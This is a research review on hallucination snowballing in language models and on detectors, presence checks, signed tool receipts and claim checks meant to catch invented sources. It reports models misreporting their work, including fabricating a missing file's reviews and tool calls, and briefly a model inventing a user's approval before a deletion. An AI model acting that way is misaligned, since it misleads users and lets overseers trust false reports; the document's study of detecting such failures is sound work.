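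| Imaginary model | a | b | Relative risk | Average run | Share unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No snowballing | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.25 claims | 20% |
| Large model with snowballing | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 claims | 29% |
| Small model with snowballing | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.33 | 5 claims | 75% |

The large model has the higher relative risk but much shorter runs. With Chakrabarti's figures for mixed responses, the same formula gives an average run of five claims for the smallest Qwen3 model and two for the 8-billion-parameter one. His subtitle, that hallucinations "snowball faster" in bigger models, is true of the relative risk but could easily mislead readers about the output.

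He also measured how accuracy changes over a response, using models of up to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama and OLMo families. On one set of prompts, the largest Qwen3 model's share of unsupported claims rose from about 11% at the start to roughly 28% at the end, a relative increase of 153%. The smallest model's share rose by 14% in relative terms, from 63% to roughly 72%.

The steady rise in relative risk may also depend on how the models choose tokens. On a smaller set of 32 prompts, Chakrabarti had the models always pick the most probable token, and the relative risk was 2.14 for the 4-billion-parameter model, 1.66 for the 8-billion one and 1.79 for a 14-billion one.

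A model's uncertainty rises when a fabrication begins, then fades quickly. Chakrabarti measured this uncertainty as entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. In the 8-billion-parameter model, entropy jumped from 0.57 to 1.39 at the first token of the first unsupported claim, then settled at 0.63. Across the four model sizes, half of the jump disappeared within 0.2 to 0.9 tokens, so a detector that relies on the rise in entropy has about one token in which to detect it.

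He compared this with how far each model disagreed with a larger one. For each possible next token x, the disagreement is

δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

where p_M is the probability that the tested model gives the token and p_O is the probability from the larger model. The average of δ, weighted by p_M, shows how far apart the two models are overall. Its variance, which Chakrabarti calls risk, shows how much the disagreement differs from token to token. The average gap took 2.5 to 3.1 tokens to fall halfway back, and the spread (the square root of the variance) took 3.4 to 4.6. These signals outlast the entropy, but only by a few words, and reading them requires a second model.

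Chakrabarti also tried semantic entropy, a detection method that samples many answers and checks whether they agree in meaning. Its scores were 28% to 34% lower for later fabrications in a run than for the one that started it. He concludes that the later ones are harder for a model to detect from its own uncertainty. But his version of the method gives a claim a low score if none of the other answers mention its subject, so some later fabrications may have scored low just because their subjects were obscure.

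### Ignorance as a rival explanation

Unsupported claims can cluster without causing one another. Suppose a model writes ten claims on each of many topics, and no claim affects any other. On half of the topics 10% of its claims are unsupported, and on the other half 80% are. An unsupported claim is then probably about a hard topic, where the next claim is probably unsupported too. Across all responses, a claim is about 3.2 times as likely to be unsupported if it follows an unsupported claim than if it follows a supported one. Keeping only the responses that contain both kinds of claim lowers this relative risk to about 2.1, which is still more than the 1.71 that Chakrabarti found for his 8-billion-parameter model.

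So his control for topic difficulty cannot rule out ignorance as the explanation. It may also hide some real snowballing, because it discards responses in which every claim is unsupported. Better evidence comes from experiments that change something partway through a response.

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether an early error leads to more errors later. They had GPT-4o write biographies, falsified the first sentence, for instance by changing a birth date, and had the model continue from there. The share of correct facts fell from 97.08% to 82.95% in the first sentence, but only from 92.01% to 91.50% in the second. Across everything after the first sentence, it rose slightly, from 90.79% to 91.17%. In unaltered biographies, an error in one fact was weakly correlated with an error in the next (about 0.1), and there was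 no clear link to errors in later facts.

They did find that longer biographies were less accurate, with 94.5% of facts correct at about 100 words and 90.5% at about 500. They attribute this to the model using up the facts it has learned well and moving on to shakier ones. When it wrote 400 words about a person's early life or career alone, 86.02% of the facts were correct, compared with 88.27% when it split the 400 words between the two topics. A shared cause like this can look like snowballing.

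Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, also planted errors but got the opposite result. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99, and asked them to keep a running total of the numbers as words came up one at a time. The models had all the information they needed, so ignorance could not explain their mistakes. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with a mix of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers they included, the more often the models made a mistake at turn 100.

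Larger models handled long conversations better than smaller ones did, but they were no better at handling past errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was error-free, but were less accurate when it contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue its context will also continue a pattern of errors.

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may be why. Removing old turns from the context also helped the models that answered without reasoning. Asking models to recheck their earlier work gave mixed results, partly because they made new mistakes while checking.

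Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures of AI agents on three more realistic benchmarks. They judged that about 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures on the three benchmarks resembled this effect, but they warn that such judgements are subjective.

Chakrabarti adjusted the tested model's probabilities for the next few tokens wherever the larger model strongly preferred a token that the tested model underrated. The adjustment reduced the variance of δ while keeping its average the same. In six models, the rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the response fell by 35% to 74%. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it fell from 34.6% to 12.8%. Increasing the variance did not help in the Qwen3 and OLMo models, so the improvement probably did not come from resampling alone.

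The result is still weak evidence for snowballing. Chakrabarti altered the later choices and left the earlier false claims in place, so he did not test their effect. He reports the best setting for each model, chosen afterwards, and the Qwen3 and OLMo results rest on about 20 responses per model. The adjustment could also add some of the larger model's knowledge, although he kept the average fixed to prevent that.

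In another version he adjusted only the words between two consecutive unsupported claims, which prevented 21% to 60% of the second fabrications. But he had picked pairs in which the second claim was unsupported, so almost any change that made the model write a different claim would have produced some supported ones. Without the adjustment, the 8-billion-parameter model follows an unsupported claim with a supported one 35% to 50% of the time, and the adjustment prevented 33% to 39% of its second fabrications.

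The conflicting results make more sense if snowballing depends on how much the later text relies on the false claim. An actor's films do not depend on his birth date, so GPT-4o could get the date wrong and the films right. A model that has said 9,677 is not prime cannot explain why without making another false claim. The running totals fall in between, since each one includes the one before.

### When the whole source is missing

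A missing source is the extreme case because everything the AI model says about its contents depends on the invention. In the two-state model, b is 1, so the run of unsupported claims lasts until the AI model stops describing the file or admits that the file is missing. A biographer who gets an actor's birth date wrong can still go on to describe a film the actor really made, but the model in the kettle example has no real reviews to describe.

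A model can carry an error forward without making any new mistakes. Sinha and colleagues scored the running totals only on whether the model added the latest number correctly to its previous total. If the total was 10 too high at turn 3 and the model added correctly from then on, it would get full marks for every later turn and still be 10 too high at turn 100. Likewise, "70% positive" is correct arithmetic on invented reviews. Reasoning models may be better at avoiding new errors, but that does not help when the input is fabricated.

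*MedBench v5* (2026), a benchmark for medical models, checks each claim in a multi-turn case against the clinical facts released so far, then measures how often the model reuses unsupported claims as premises for later diagnostic reasoning. A model could score badly on this measure even if it reasoned faultlessly from an invented symptom.

A model's ability to recover depends on having a source to go back to. In *MM-Snowball*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested image models in 4,992 six-turn conversations. The third turn introduced a false premise about the picture, such as calling a cheetah a leopard. Accuracy fell sharply from the third turn to the fifth, then recovered considerably in the sixth, when the prompt told the model to look closely at the image again. Some of the drop may reflect harder questions, since those turns were designed to mislead. But the recovery suggests that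 the models could still use the image after several turns of error.

That instruction cannot help when there is no image, and in the missing-image tests a similar one made most models invent more.

If a user asked ten questions about the missing file in ten separate sessions, the model could invent all ten answers because the file is missing each time, even though no answer could influence another. Those answers would probably conflict, as Gemini 3 Pro's did about the missing newspaper. In a single conversation, the model has its earlier answers in context and tends to stay consistent with them. This doesn't make the answers more accurate, but it leaves fewer contradictions for a reader to notice.

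## The case for catching the first unsupported step

When everything in an answer depends on one piece of made-up material, it makes sense to look for where that material first appears. A flag there covers all the later steps and may come early enough to prevent them. Some evidence also suggests that inventions are easiest to detect as they start.

### Dependence between steps

In the kettle example, anyone who flags the invented reviews at step 2 can throw out steps 3 to 5 without reading them. Checking each step separately is harder, because step 4 is correct arithmetic and step 5 is sensible advice, and it isn't obvious whether either should count as an error.

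People who design maths tests have the same problem. Suppose a solution gets x = 2 when it should get x = 3, then works out that x² + 1 = 5. The second step follows from the first, but its result is wrong. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example to explain why its test asks only for the earliest error. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead counts every step that derives from a mistake as wrong. Under either rule, the first error is enough to fail the whole solution.

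This argument is strongest when the whole source is missing. It is weaker when later steps don't depend on the first error. For example, if a model gets an actor's birth date wrong and then lists his films correctly, discarding everything after the date would waste good material.

### Step-by-step supervision in mathematics

The practice of stopping at the first error is older than research on missing inputs. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) compared two ways of training a reward model, which is a model that scores another model's work. Outcome supervision labels only a solution's final answer as right or wrong, while process supervision labels each step.

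People labelled 800,000 steps, from 75,000 solutions to maths problems, as positive, negative or neutral. For a flawed solution, the reward model learned only from the labels up to and including the first incorrect step. Lightman and colleagues stopped there to keep the labelling work close to that of judging whole solutions, since without an answer key a person has to find a mistake to know that a solution is wrong. This also simplified the comparison between judging steps (process supervision) and judging whole solutions, because the only extra information in process supervision was the location of the first mistake.

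The reward model's score for a solution is the probability that every step is correct:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Ten steps with a probability of 0.99 each give a score of 0.90. If one of them drops to 0.1, the score falls to 0.09, even though the other nine are still at 0.99.

Lightman and colleagues tested the reward model by having it pick the best of many solutions to each problem. Its picks were right on 78.2% of a set of 500 problems. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, it got 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models were trained on different solutions, but process supervision also did better in a smaller comparison that used the same solutions for both. So labels that stop at the first mistake are good for training a reward model. However, the reward model ranked finished solutions,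 so the experiment did not test whether stopping a model partway would help.

ProcessBench made finding the first error a test in its own right. It has 3,400 solutions by open models, and human experts marked the earliest error in each or recorded that there was none. If a checker names the right step in a share *a* of the flawed solutions and passes a share *b* of the correct ones, its score is

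F1 = 2ab ÷ (a + b)

usually multiplied by 100. A checker that approves everything scores zero. In 2024, GPT-4o scored 61.9 and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9.

Zheng and colleagues also found that, in the hardest of their four problem sets, 51.8% of the solutions with a correct final answer contained a faulty step, which is a good reason to check steps as well as answers. But even experts had trouble agreeing on where solutions went wrong. The first three annotators all chose the same step for only 47.8% of the flawed solutions kept from that set. The researchers discarded about 30% of all solutions, mostly because too few annotators agreed.

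### What an early stop saves

*Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) describes a detector that reads a model's activations while the model writes. In its example, the risk score jumps as the model writes "Zurich" in "The capital of France is Zurich." On average, the detector raised the alarm about 1.2 tokens after a factual error began, and stopping there prevented 18.4 tokens of further text. Of the tokens it flagged, 71.8% belonged to hallucinated names or other entities, and it caught 68.4% of such tokens.

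Eighteen tokens take almost no compute to generate. Stopping early matters more when the rest of the output is long, or when people or other software will use it. If the kettle company's software saves the "70% positive" figure in a database, other reports may cite it, and somebody later has to find and correct them all. When Anthropic's Fable 5.1 made up a user's approval for a deletion, a check at the end of the session would have come too late to prevent the deletion.

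These savings depend on a detector that can identify the error without the text that follows it, but some of the better methods need that text.

### Entropy at the first invented word

The formula for entropy, the measure of uncertainty that Chakrabarti used, adds up a term for each possible next token x:

H = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

Suppose the kettle model is making up a complaint. It has written "The" and has to choose which part is faulty. It picks "lid", and then has to say what is wrong with the lid. For simplicity, treat each word as one token and allow only four options each time. These probabilities are invented:

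| Text so far | Options for the next word | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "The" | lid 40%, cord 30%, switch 20%, spout 10% | 1.28 |
| "The lid" | sticks 97%, leaks 1%, jams 1%, wobbles 1% | 0.17 |

The context doesn't specify which part is faulty, so the model's probability is spread over several possible parts. Once it has written "lid", the next word is easy to predict, and the entropy drops even though the complaint is still fictional. If the model had a real review about a sticking lid, it could copy "lid" with low entropy. However, entropy also rises at harmless choices. A model that is equally likely to begin a summary with "Most" or "Many" has an entropy of 0.69 at that point, and either word could be accurate.

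Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, looked for this pattern in RAGTruth, a collection of model answers based on supplied documents. Annotators had marked any passages that the documents contradict or do not support. Snel and Oh recomputed the token probabilities for four open models, three sizes of Llama 2 and one Mistral model. Each model had between 1,395 and 1,953 marked passages, typically six to eight tokens long.

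Entropy and similar measures separated the marked tokens from the unmarked ones with an AUC close to 0.8 for the first token of a passage. For later tokens, the AUC was barely above chance. This fits well with Chakrabarti's finding that uncertainty fades within about a token of the first fabrication.

The AUC of 0.8 is an average, and Snel and Oh found that the signal varied heavily between responses. They describe their work as an analysis of the pattern and don't claim to have built a usable detector. The results also may not carry over to cases where a file is missing, because the models date from 2023 and had real documents to work from.

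*Entropogram-guided Visual Realignment Decoding* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent support. It analysed 1,228 answers by Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about pictures. Entropy rose by 0.245 on average at the first hallucinated token, compared with 0.012 at a randomly chosen token in a correct answer. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because hallucinations tend to begin at content words, where a model has more options, while a random token is often something like "of".

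Their other figures are less encouraging for a detector. Sharp rises in entropy occurred at 10.1% of tokens in hallucinated answers and 8.5% in correct ones, so a correct answer of 100 tokens would have eight or nine on average. Hallucinated answers also had longer stretches of low entropy, so a detector that only flags uncertainty would miss much of what the model invents confidently.

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, got mixed results with probes that score each sentence of a model's reasoning. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was about 0.89 in the first third of the reasoning and 0.82 in the last third, so the probes separated errors from sound sentences better early on. But at a fixed threshold they caught only about a third of the early errors, compared with more than 80% of the late ones. Lu and colleagues attribute this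 partly to weaker evidence early on and partly to the smaller number of early errors. A lower threshold at the start would catch more errors but raise more false alarms. The paper uses "early" to mean position in the reasoning, so an early error need not be the first in a run of errors.

### Using the neighbouring words

If the first invented word is the easiest to detect, a detector could use it to raise its scores for the words that follow. Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, built a detector that takes neighbouring words into account. It works in two stages:

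1. It computes 33 numbers for each word. Some record whether the word appears in the source document and how much of the recent text is new. Others come from a model that judges whether the source supports the sentence, and from a small language model that measures how surprising the word is.
2. A small neural network reads these numbers along the whole answer, in both directions, and gives each word a probability of being hallucinated.

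In RAGTruth, 90.2% of words that follow a hallucinated word are also hallucinated, compared with 0.6% of words that follow a sound one. By the earlier formula for the average run, a hallucination lasts about ten words. The first rate is 150 times the second, whereas the ratio was less than 3 for the whole claims that Chakrabarti studied. Much of the difference must come from the labelling, because annotators mark whole phrases, which gives every word in a phrase the same label.

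Itkin compared several detectors that all use the same 33 numbers:

| Detector | AUC |
|---|---|
| Scores each word alone, simple model | 0.730 |
| Scores each word alone, larger neural network | 0.765 |
| Reads the whole answer with its words shuffled | 0.791 |
| Reads forwards only | 0.802 |
| Reads backwards only | 0.817 |
| Reads in both directions | 0.840 |

Word order helps. The method also doesn't need access to the internals of the model that wrote the answer, and its AUC fell by less than 4% on text from models absent from its training data.

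The detector is much less useful for finding where a hallucination begins. Entropy, as measured by the small language model, rose at the first hallucinated word, from 1.18 to 1.66 on average. But the detector located that word to within three words with a precision of only 17.1% and a recall of 29.8%. Its hallucination score kept rising through a passage, from 0.45 just before the start to 0.65 by the twentieth word. Reading backwards worked better than reading forwards, which Itkin attributes to the 33 numbers already containing running totals from earlier in the text. The results are good evidence that hallucinated words come in runs, but the detector's scores are highest well after a run has started. The version that reads in both directions needs the finished text, so it cannot stop a hallucination early. Itkin suggests using a forward-only version for that.

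### First-error checkers in 2026

Checkers that read whole steps of reasoning do better than this, at least in mathematics. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-Ben*, tested recent models on ProcessBench and on 3,595 new solutions to problems in science and logic. The scores use the F1 formula above:

| Checker | ProcessBench (maths) | LSR-Ben (science and logic) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model | 78.3 | 37.4 |
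| GPT-5.5, reasoning off | 72.7 | 50.1 |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning on | 80.1 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, reasoning off | 83.4 | 63.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, reasoning on | 84.4 | 64.4 |

None of these ProcessBench scores beats the 87.9 that o1-mini got in 2024. The two studies may have used different prompts, and disputed labels may limit how high any checker can score. Outside mathematics, every checker did much worse, and the specialised reward model lost more than half its score.

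The type of error closest to misreporting a source is a step that contradicts the information given, such as placing John in London when the problem puts him in New York. With reasoning off, GPT-5.5 missed 10.8% of such steps when they were the first error, while the four best reward models missed about half on average.

Harder mathematics also lowers the scores. Pandit and colleagues collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, mostly to open-ended problems from recent competitions, and had experts grade all 1,860 steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 37.3 at finding the first error. GPT-5 scored 69.7 at the same task and 89.5 at judging whether a solution contained any error, which might be enough for someone who only wants to know whether to discard an answer.

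The first error is hard to find while a model is still writing because the later steps, which help identify it, don't exist yet. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker, also called GPRM, trained to judge each step using the steps before and after it. Without the later steps, it found the first error in 49.2% of cases, chose the wrong step in 37.6% and missed the error in the rest. With them, it chose the wrong step in only 15.7%. Much of the improvement came from steps that look like mistakes but turn out to be useful detours. The largest version scored 75.8 on ProcessBench and found the earliest error in 54% of a set of failed agent trajectories.

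This complicates the argument that stopping early saves work, because the later steps it would prevent help to locate the error. The problem may be smaller for fabricated inputs. If a checker has a record that no file arrived, it can identify the first invented review as unsourced without reading the later recommendation about the hinge. But none of these tests includes a missing file, so this is untested.

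### False alarms

Most requests include their inputs, so a detector's false alarms can far outnumber its correct flags. Suppose 1 request in 200 lacks its input and the model invents one every time. In 10,000 requests, the detector from the earlier example, with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, would correctly flag 0.90 × 50 = 45 answers and wrongly flag 0.05 × 9,950 = 497.5. Only 45 ÷ (45 + 497.5), or about 8%, of its flags would be right.

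This assumes one test per answer. A detector that tests five steps separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, would wrongly flag 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% of sound answers if the false alarms were independent. Only about 2% of its flags would then be right, even if it caught all 50 fabrications. With 20 steps, it would wrongly flag 64% of sound answers, and fewer than 1% of its flags would be right. To wrongly flag only 5% of sound 20-step answers, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.26% per step, and a threshold that strict would miss more fabrications. In practice, false alarms probably cluster in the same answers, which would make these figures less extreme.

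Real checkers raise many false alarms. When Sun and colleagues gave flawed solutions to GPT-5.5 with its reasoning turned off, it flagged a step that came before the first error 41.7% of the time.

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, found that a prompt demanding strict step-by-step grading was enough to make most models reject many correct proofs, though they also accepted almost no flawed ones. The prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of correct proofs it accepts and the share of flawed proofs it rejects) by 27.3%. Naik and colleagues suggest that a model going step by step may miss how the rest of a proof resolves an apparent gap.

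Combining several checks reduces these errors. The same study ran 12 checks on each proof, using eight different prompts, and accepted the proof if at least eight checks approved it. This raised the balanced accuracy of smaller models by up to 9.1% and made their verdicts more consistent. It also takes 12 model calls per proof, which would offset some of what stopping early saves.

The detector could also run fewer tests, because catching a fabricated input only requires testing the first sentence that claims to report what a source contains. That brings the number of tests back to one per source, but about 92% of the detector's flags would still be wrong in the example above.

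The false alarms might be acceptable if each flag only triggers a quick lookup of whether the attachment arrived, which could dismiss nearly all of them in a fraction of a second. But if the lookup is that quick and reliable, the software might as well run it on all 10,000 requests and do without the detector. A detector is more useful when a lookup cannot settle the question, for example when a tool reports "OK" but returns a corrupted value.

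### When the model never writes the first step

At step 1 of the kettle example, the model proceeds as if the file were there, and it may write nothing to show this. If it then goes straight to the summary, it might begin with "Most buyers like how fast the kettle boils." Many real summaries begin with "Most buyers", so the first words may be no more uncertain than usual, in which case no token visibly marks where the invention starts.

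The entropy evidence is also less relevant here. In RAGTruth, a model typically follows its documents at first and then departs from them, so the detector can compare the invented words with the sound ones before them. A model with no file may hold the false assumption from its first word, so the detector would have no sound words to use for comparison.

The first unsupported step is then the opening sentence of the summary, and flagging it would still stop the 70% figure and the claim about the hinge. But that sentence looks normal, so a checker would have to know that no reviews arrived.

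One way to catch the first unsupported step is to make the model write down what material it assumes it has. Sethi and colleagues greatly reduced dishonest answers by requiring Gemini 2.5 Flash to state first whether retrieval had worked. They tested this on failed tools, but software could similarly ask a model to begin by listing the files it has received. If the model listed a file of customer reviews that nobody had attached, a program could catch the error on the first line by comparing the list with the upload record.

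## The case for checking the output against what was supplied

Even if the model never lists its files, a program can compare the upload record with the finished answer. On this view, it only matters whether the material from the user and the tools supports the answer's claims, so nobody needs to find the first unsupported step or work out what the model was thinking. A presence check shows whether the material arrived, and a claim check shows whether the answer matches it.

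### Presence checks

A presence check is ordinary code that runs outside the model. It checks whether a file arrived, how many pages the software read from it, and whether each tool returned a result or an error. If something is missing, the software can stop before the model writes anything. *EidosDoc* (2026) describes a question-answering system that returns "Not enough information" without calling the language model when its search finds no relevant passages.

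Partly read documents need a similar rule. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a Japanese university hospital's system, which puts either all of an attachment's text or none of it into the model's context. If the text doesn't fit, the model has to work through the file with other tools. The designers wanted to stop the model from reading part of a document and answering as if it had read everything.

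Tools need a more detailed record, because a model can claim to have called one when it didn't. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, proposes signed receipts:

1. The model asks for a tool, such as an email search.
2. The surrounding software runs the search and writes a receipt with the tool's name, the number of results and key facts such as the senders' names.
3. The software signs the receipt with a secret key that the model cannot access.
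4. A checker compares the model's answer with the receipts.

If the answer cites a receipt that does not exist, the model made up the call. If the receipt records three emails and the answer mentions five, the model misreported a real result.

Basu tested this on 1,800 simulated answers, 1,200 of them with planted errors. The system caught 94.2% of invented tool calls and wrongly flagged 4% of sound answers, adding less than 15 milliseconds per answer. A method that measured how similar each claim was in meaning to the tool's output caught 52% of all errors and wrongly flagged 18% of sound answers. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91% for the system, but the rates for the six equally common types of error average 87%. Planted errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones.

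*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) tested receipts on 60 live replies from agents whose tools sometimes failed. The software looks for sentences that claim a completed action, then searches for a receipt showing that the action succeeded. It caught 25 of the 26 replies with unsupported claims, but also flagged 13 of the 34 sound ones. Seven of those 13 false alarms occurred because it misread sentences like "attempted X, but failed". Without the receipts, it flagged 24 of the 34 sound replies.

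Checking a program's state directly also works better than judging an agent's account of it. *OpenComputer* (2026) compares two ways of deciding whether an agent completed a task. A program that inspected the application agreed with human reviewers on 113 of 120 tasks, while a language model that studied the agent's log and screenshots agreed on 95. An incident in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reverses the kettle example. An agent emailed a new employee that the staff handbook was attached, but its call to the email tool contained no attachment. Someone who read only the email could not tell whether the model had failed to attach the file or the mail server had lost it.

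### Claim checks

A claim check splits the answer into separate claims, looks for a passage in the source that supports each one, and flags those without a match. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) gives a simple formula for the result:

F = (1/|C|) × Σ 1{g(c, E) = supported}

C is the set of checkable claims in the answer, E is the evidence, and g is the rule for deciding whether the evidence supports a claim c. The formula divides the number of supported claims by the total, so an answer with eight supported claims out of ten scores 80%.

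Deciding whether the source supports a claim is the hard part of this check. Matching words and numbers is not enough. An answer could claim that an account's balance exceeded its limit, and both figures could appear in the source, even though the balance was below the limit. Matching can also miss a supported claim that shares hardly any words with the passage that supports it.

Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, suggests a version of this check in which the model looks for a direct quotation to support each claim in its draft and removes any claim for which it finds none. A model that invents reviews can also invent quotations, so a program should search the uploaded file for the exact words. That search takes little compute and doesn't depend on the model quoting accurately.

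Narrow questions may also be easier for a model to answer than broad ones. In *FormalJudge*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) used a program to read the structured parts of an agent's record and had a language model answer yes/no questions about the rest. A logic solver then combined the answers. This method beat having a language model judge the whole record by 16.6% on average. But the "correct" verdicts came from a vote among three language models, one of which was also the judge in the main comparison, so the tests partly measured agreement with those models.

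### Both checks on the customer reviews

The presence check is enough in the kettle company's case. The request mentions an attachment but the upload record shows none, so the software can ask the employee to attach the file. If the model has already answered, the software can discard the answer without checking its contents.

Suppose the company runs only the claim check, using the upload record as the source. The check finds no passage about boiling speed or lids and no reviews from which to count 70%, so it flags all three claims. The new hinge is a recommendation, which no review has to state, but it depends on the complaint about the lid, so it is unsupported too.

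The check must handle an empty source correctly, though. A check that only looks for contradictions between the answer and the file will pass any answer when the file is empty. *Replayable Financial Agents* recommends reporting that the evidence is missing instead of giving the answer a perfect score.

If the real file is supplied, with four hundred reviews that mostly complain about the power cord, the presence check passes and the claim check has to catch any errors. No single review contains the figure 70%, so the checker must classify all four hundred and count the results.

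### How invented reviews become evidence

A claim check can fail completely if the checker takes the whole conversation as its source:

1. The model writes ten invented reviews into the conversation.
2. It summarises them and reports "70% positive".
3. The software sends the conversation to a checker and asks whether it supports the summary.
4. The checker finds ten reviews, seven of them favourable.
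5. It marks "70% positive" as supported.

| Claim | Result using the upload record | Result using the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Most buyers like how fast the kettle boils | Unsupported | Supported by the invented reviews |
| 70% of the reviews are positive | Unsupported | Supported, because seven of ten are favourable |
| A minority struggle with the lid | Unsupported | Supported by three invented complaints |
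| **Share supported** | **0%** | **100%** |

The checker makes no mistake in reading the text. The answer is perfectly source-faithful to the ten reviews, but the model wrote them.

Some real checkers accept this kind of evidence. *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (2026) includes a judge prompt that counts a claim as grounded if either a supplied passage or the earlier conversation supports it. This is reasonable for that test, which always supplies a passage and allows the model to refer back to earlier discussion. But under the same prompt, the invented reviews would count as evidence if the model had written them in an earlier turn.

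*Grounded Continuation* (2026) describes a checker that deliberately uses the conversation as its source. It tests whether a reply depends on a statement that still stands, so it can catch a model relying on something the user has withdrawn. This is useful for checking consistency, but invented reviews would pass if nobody had withdrawn them.

The remedy is to record where each piece of text came from when it enters the system, and to exclude the model's own text from the evidence. Maxwell calls it "provenance collapse" when software stores unverified model text in long-term memory alongside tool results, with nothing to distinguish them. A later session may then treat an old invention as a fact. In Maxwell's system, each memory entry needs a signature for its type of source, and the software has no signature for model text. In a test, the database rejected all 100 unauthorised entries, half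 of them model text and half with forged signatures. A record of sources would also have exposed the approval that Fable 5.1 invented before a deletion, because no message from the user contained it.

### When a second agent receives only the summary

The same failure can happen even if the checker never sees the model's conversation. Suppose the kettle company's first agent passes its summary to a second agent, which writes a report for managers. A third agent checks the report against the summary and finds that everything matches. Although the summary was supplied to the third agent, the first agent wrote it, so the check has to go back to material from outside the whole system.

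Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a similar chain of four agents for financial reports. In their example, the first agent changes a company's costs from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The second uses the false figure to calculate an 8.3% rise, the third attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions, and a reviewer without the original documents approves the result.

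They planted 346 such errors after the first agent had done its work. GPT-4o, working without the sources, caught 72.0% of them at that stage but only 50.9% in the final reports. A program with the correct figures caught 91.9% at the first stage and 67.1% in the final reports. Access to the source helped at both stages, but the errors were harder to match against it once other agents had reworked them.

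With a check after every agent, 16.2% of the errors remained in the final reports, compared with 58.4% with a single check at the end. This comparison is biased against the single check, because the checks between agents passed on corrections while the final check could only report errors. The 58.4% is therefore a poor measure of how many errors a final check can detect, and the program's 67.1% is a better one.

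In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) had seven models judge records of agents' work, then judge them again with some of the detail hidden. When the models could see only the result of a delegated task, they lost 30.9% of the verdicts they had previously got right. Across this and two other ways of hiding detail, restoring the detail recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts. The losses include cases where a model gave no usable verdict, which is often the right response to missing evidence. Models that gave a verdict directly were more likely to get it wrong, while those that had to cite their evidence tended to abstain.

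### Finding facts and inventing them

In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and found that choosing a model that is good at reading documents does not make it safe to skip these checks. Roig filled a database with fictional facts and used templates to generate documents from it. Because the database contains every fact in the documents, a program can score the answers without a human or another model as judge.

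Some questions were about a fact in a single document, and the model's grounding score is the share of these it answered correctly. Others were about a person or thing that appears in none of the documents, or about a detail that a particular document omits. The model's fabrication rate is the share of these for which it made up an answer. In the kettle example, one such question might be what a non-existent reviewer thought of the lid.

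Roig ran every model eight times at each of four temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens. All 35 models read about 32,000 tokens of documents, 26 also read 128,000, and 11 read 200,000. The study used 172 billion tokens in total. These are the best scores for several models at the shortest length:

| Model | Grounding score | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.72% | 1.19% |
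| GLM 4.5 Air | 91.47% | 3.37% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.73% | 28.08% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.18% | 49.50% |

GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B were about equally good at finding facts, but Llama invented answers almost 15 times as often. The median model had a fabrication rate of about 25%. At 200,000 tokens, every model's rate was at least 10%, and GLM 4.6's was 69.53%, up from 7.04% at the shortest length.

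In the published scores at the shortest length, models that are better at finding facts tend to invent less. The correlation between grounding and fabrication is about −0.7, which is stronger than Roig's description of the two abilities as "weakly correlated" suggests. But the grounding score is still a poor guide to a particular model's fabrication rate, as the two Llama models show.

The study tested models from 2025 or earlier, none of them from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It always supplied the documents, so it tested how models handle missing facts but not missing files. Even so, a benchmark that asks only about facts in the source cannot show what a model does when the information is missing.

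### Claims that mix the source with outside knowledge

Language models that act as judges tend to confuse whether a claim is true with whether it is in the source. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, using 1,336 summaries of news articles. Some summaries were accurate. The researchers gave others a true detail that the article did not contain, such as describing Belfast as "a city of the United Kingdom", and gave the rest a false detail, such as "a city in America". The judge had to sort the summaries into these three groups.

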